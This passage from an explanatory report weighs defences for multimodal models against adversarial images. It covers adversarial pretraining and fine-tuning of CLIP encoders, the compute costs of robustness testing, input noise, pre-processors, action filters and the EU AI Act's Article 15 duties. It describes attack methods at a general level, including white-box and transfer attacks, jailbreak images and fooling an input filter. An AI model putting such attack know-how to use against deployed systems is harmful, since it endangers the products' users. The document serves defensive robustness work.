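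All these fine-tuned models had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, and Zhao and Bagchi credit that robust start for the stability. Starting from a robust base model may therefore let later adversarial training use about a quarter of the compute, but the same saving may not apply to ordinary CLIP. One-step attacks would cut FARE from eleven passes per image to two, but the FARE encoder that *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trained with two-step attacks was already much weaker than one trained with ten-step attacks.

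Zhao and Bagchi also report each model's peak robustness during training. To match their results, a developer has to test intermediate versions of the model with a multi-step attack and keep the most robust one.

### Developers who pretrain their own models

A developer who pretrains can use either route or combine them. For a large laboratory, the computation is a minor expense. By the count above, training ΔCLIP's image encoder took roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/1,400 of the 10²⁵ above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The possible loss of accuracy on clean images is probably a stronger deterrent than the cost.

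But adversarial pretraining is slow to revise, because the developer has to choose the attacks and budgets before a long run begins. If someone then discovers a new kind of attack, repeating a run like ΔCLIP's would take another week on 256 chips, plus preparation and testing. Products built on the old encoder would stay exposed until their developers retrained and tested them with the new one.

A developer who chooses adversarial pretraining is still likely to need fine-tuning for updates, because a short round of fine-tuning on a new attack would be faster than repeating the pretraining. Starting from a robust model might also allow one-step training, which takes less compute. Further training can weaken a robust encoder's existing defences, so the developer would have to test them again after the update.

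Before each release, the developer needs to test the encoder alone and inside a complete multimodal model, under white-box attacks at several budgets. Publishing the results would spare users some of this testing, but they would still have to test their own adapted versions. When the developer moves to a new generation of encoder, it has to repeat the adversarial part of pretraining, which costs about 3.5 times as much as ordinary training.

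### Firms that build on open weights

A firm that runs an open model can replace the model's encoder with a public FARE encoder without any training, if the model uses the matching version of CLIP. The firm can also fine-tune the encoder itself, or build a new multimodal model around ΔCLIP or AdvXLCLIP-L. Building a new model takes enough data and computation to train a LLaVA, but the firm doesn't have to pretrain anything.

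Fine-tuning with FARE takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take a single A100 a day or two. Thorough testing can take longer. Malik and colleagues tested 25 images with three target sentences each and ran every targeted attack for 10,000 steps, which required 750,000 passes through the whole of LLaVA at each budget. If LLaVA's language model processes about 640 tokens per pass, testing at one budget takes about one and a half times as much computation as FARE's entire fine-tuning.

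The ensemble attack needs less computation, but the total grows when it is run on several datasets and budgets. With 100 steps against each of five captions for 500 images, it can take up to 250,000 passes, or about half of FARE's training computation. Weak models are quicker to test this way than robust ones.

The firm should run at least some of these tests on its own images and tasks, and recheck clean accuracy on them. Published scores are a reasonable basis for choosing an encoder, but they don't cover changes the firm makes later.

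If existing methods cover an attack, a prepared team could probably fine-tune and test a new encoder within about a week. Defending against attacks such as patches would take longer, because the team would first have to find out whether adversarial training against them works on CLIP.

A FARE encoder is a drop-in replacement only for the original encoder it was trained to imitate, so a firm that switches to a multimodal model with a different encoder needs a new robust one. Public robust encoders are mostly versions of CLIP, so the firm may have to train its own. If the new model's developer trained the encoder together with the language model, the firm would have to apply FARE to that altered encoder, which Schlarmann and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

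### Customers of a closed model

A company that sends images to a commercial model through an API can't replace the encoder or compute gradients, so it depends on the provider for either training-time defence. Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, and a customer could in principle upload attacked images with correct answers. But the customer would have to generate those attacks using other models, and there is no good evidence that training on them makes a closed multimodal model robust.

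The customer can't measure white-box robustness either. It can send adversarial images crafted against public encoders, which might work if the product contains a related encoder, and it can try attacks that need only the model's answers. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but failed attacks are weak evidence that the product would withstand an attacker with better access. Before buying, the customer can ask the provider for results under adaptive attacks, including the attack budgets and the number of attempts.

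Only the provider can repair the model after a new attack, and the customer may not know when the repair will come. The customer can change the surrounding system much sooner, for example by no longer accepting images from unknown sources or by requiring a person to approve any payment that depends on one.

A provider may also replace the model when it chooses. The customer should then repeat its tests, and will have time to do so if the provider offers a version of the model that doesn't change. Reusing a saved set of attacked images makes retesting quick, but if the attacks targeted the old model, the new one will seem more robust than it is, as happened with Gemini 2.5.

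### Defences that need no retraining of the model

Adding random noise to each image is the simplest option. Against attackers who can't fully adapt to it, noise made an ordinary LLaVA about as robust as models with robust encoders, with little loss in performance on clean images. Malik and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the features of attacked images with those of the originals. For ordinary CLIP, strong noise raised the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. For their adversarially trained LLaVA, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little to correct and it hardly changed.

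A customer of a closed model could also add noise, since this changes only the image, but the tests on LLaVA don't show how well it would work on a commercial product.

With a test-time counterattack, the deployer computes a second perturbation for each incoming image to move its features away from where the attacker put them. API customers can't use this defence because it requires the encoder's gradients. It also adds several passes through the encoder to every request, whereas a robust encoder takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same size. Malik and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied visual test-time defences on CLIP as a classifier. One exception is purification, in which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) redraws a jailbreak image to remove the perturbation before the image reaches a multimodal model.

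A deployer can also train a small separate network to clean images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, built such a pre-processor, called CRoPD, without using the main model during its training. It is an auto-encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of features and then rebuilds the image from them. Its training minimises

$$\sum_x \Big( \|D(E(x)) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\text{con}}\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big) \Big)$$

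where E compresses the image and D rebuilds it. The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second is a contrastive loss that keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean one and away from those of other images, and λ sets its weight. An accurate copy isn't enough by itself, because an ordinary model can misclassify an image that differs only slightly from the original.

The table shows results on two datasets of small images under white-box attacks at 8/255. ARAE is an auto-encoder adversarially trained only to copy images accurately.

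| Dataset | Pre-processor | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.6% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARAE | 88.0% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CRoPD | 79.3% | 40.3% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.1% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARAE | 76.0% | 47.9% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CRoPD | 80.1% | 56.6% | 18.3% |

The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are suspicious. AutoAttack includes a stronger version of PGD, so it should leave fewer images correctly classified than plain PGD does, but it left 66.1% and plain PGD left 40.3%. The lower figure in each row is safer to trust. On CIFAR-100, the lower figure for CRoPD is 18.3%, slightly less than the 18.5% that Liu and colleagues measured for an auto-encoder without adversarial training.

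Adversarially fine-tuning the main model worked better where it was practical to try. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model kept 95.4% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary model behind the best CRoPD pre-processor. The fine-tuning was up to ten times slower than ordinary training.

CRoPD isn't ready for API customers, although its training needs no access to the main model. Liu and colleagues trained a new final layer on the main model's features for the cleaned images, which API customers usually can't do. They also tested only classifiers, so we don't know whether the cleaned images keep enough detail for a multimodal model to read text in them.

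Filters are the most widely available option, because a deployer can place them around any model. A filter on incoming images is usually another neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can try to fool the filter and the model with the same image. A filter on the model's actions is harder to attack through an image, and safeguards of this kind stopped nearly all the browser attacks in Anthropic's tests. But an action filter can block only what it classifies as harmful, so it might stop an email to a stranger but would let through a plausible false description of a photograph.

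### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in recruitment. Article 15 of the 2024 text requires these systems to have measures, where appropriate, against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, including adversarial examples. The article doesn't require adversarial training or set a perturbation budget.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026, partly because technical standards weren't ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

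A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, so a company that wants to prepare for Article 15 has to choose its own attacks and budgets and be ready to justify them.

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model rarely makes a company that model's legal provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that if a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

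Adversarial fine-tuning falls far below these limits. FARE used 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/2,500 of a third of 10²³, and even ΔCLIP's entire training would use only about a fifth of that threshold. CLIP is probably too small and specialised to count as a general-purpose model, so the rule matters mainly for complete multimodal models. Fine-tuning one encoder in such a model would take an even smaller fraction of the compute used to train the model originally.

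Even below the compute threshold, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system if it sells another firm's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or adapts it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Replacing the encoder of a high-risk system might count as a substantial modification, because it can change the system's accuracy. Changes that the original provider planned for in its conformity assessment don't count, so a deployer who expects to update its defences should ask the provider to include those updates in the assessment from the start.
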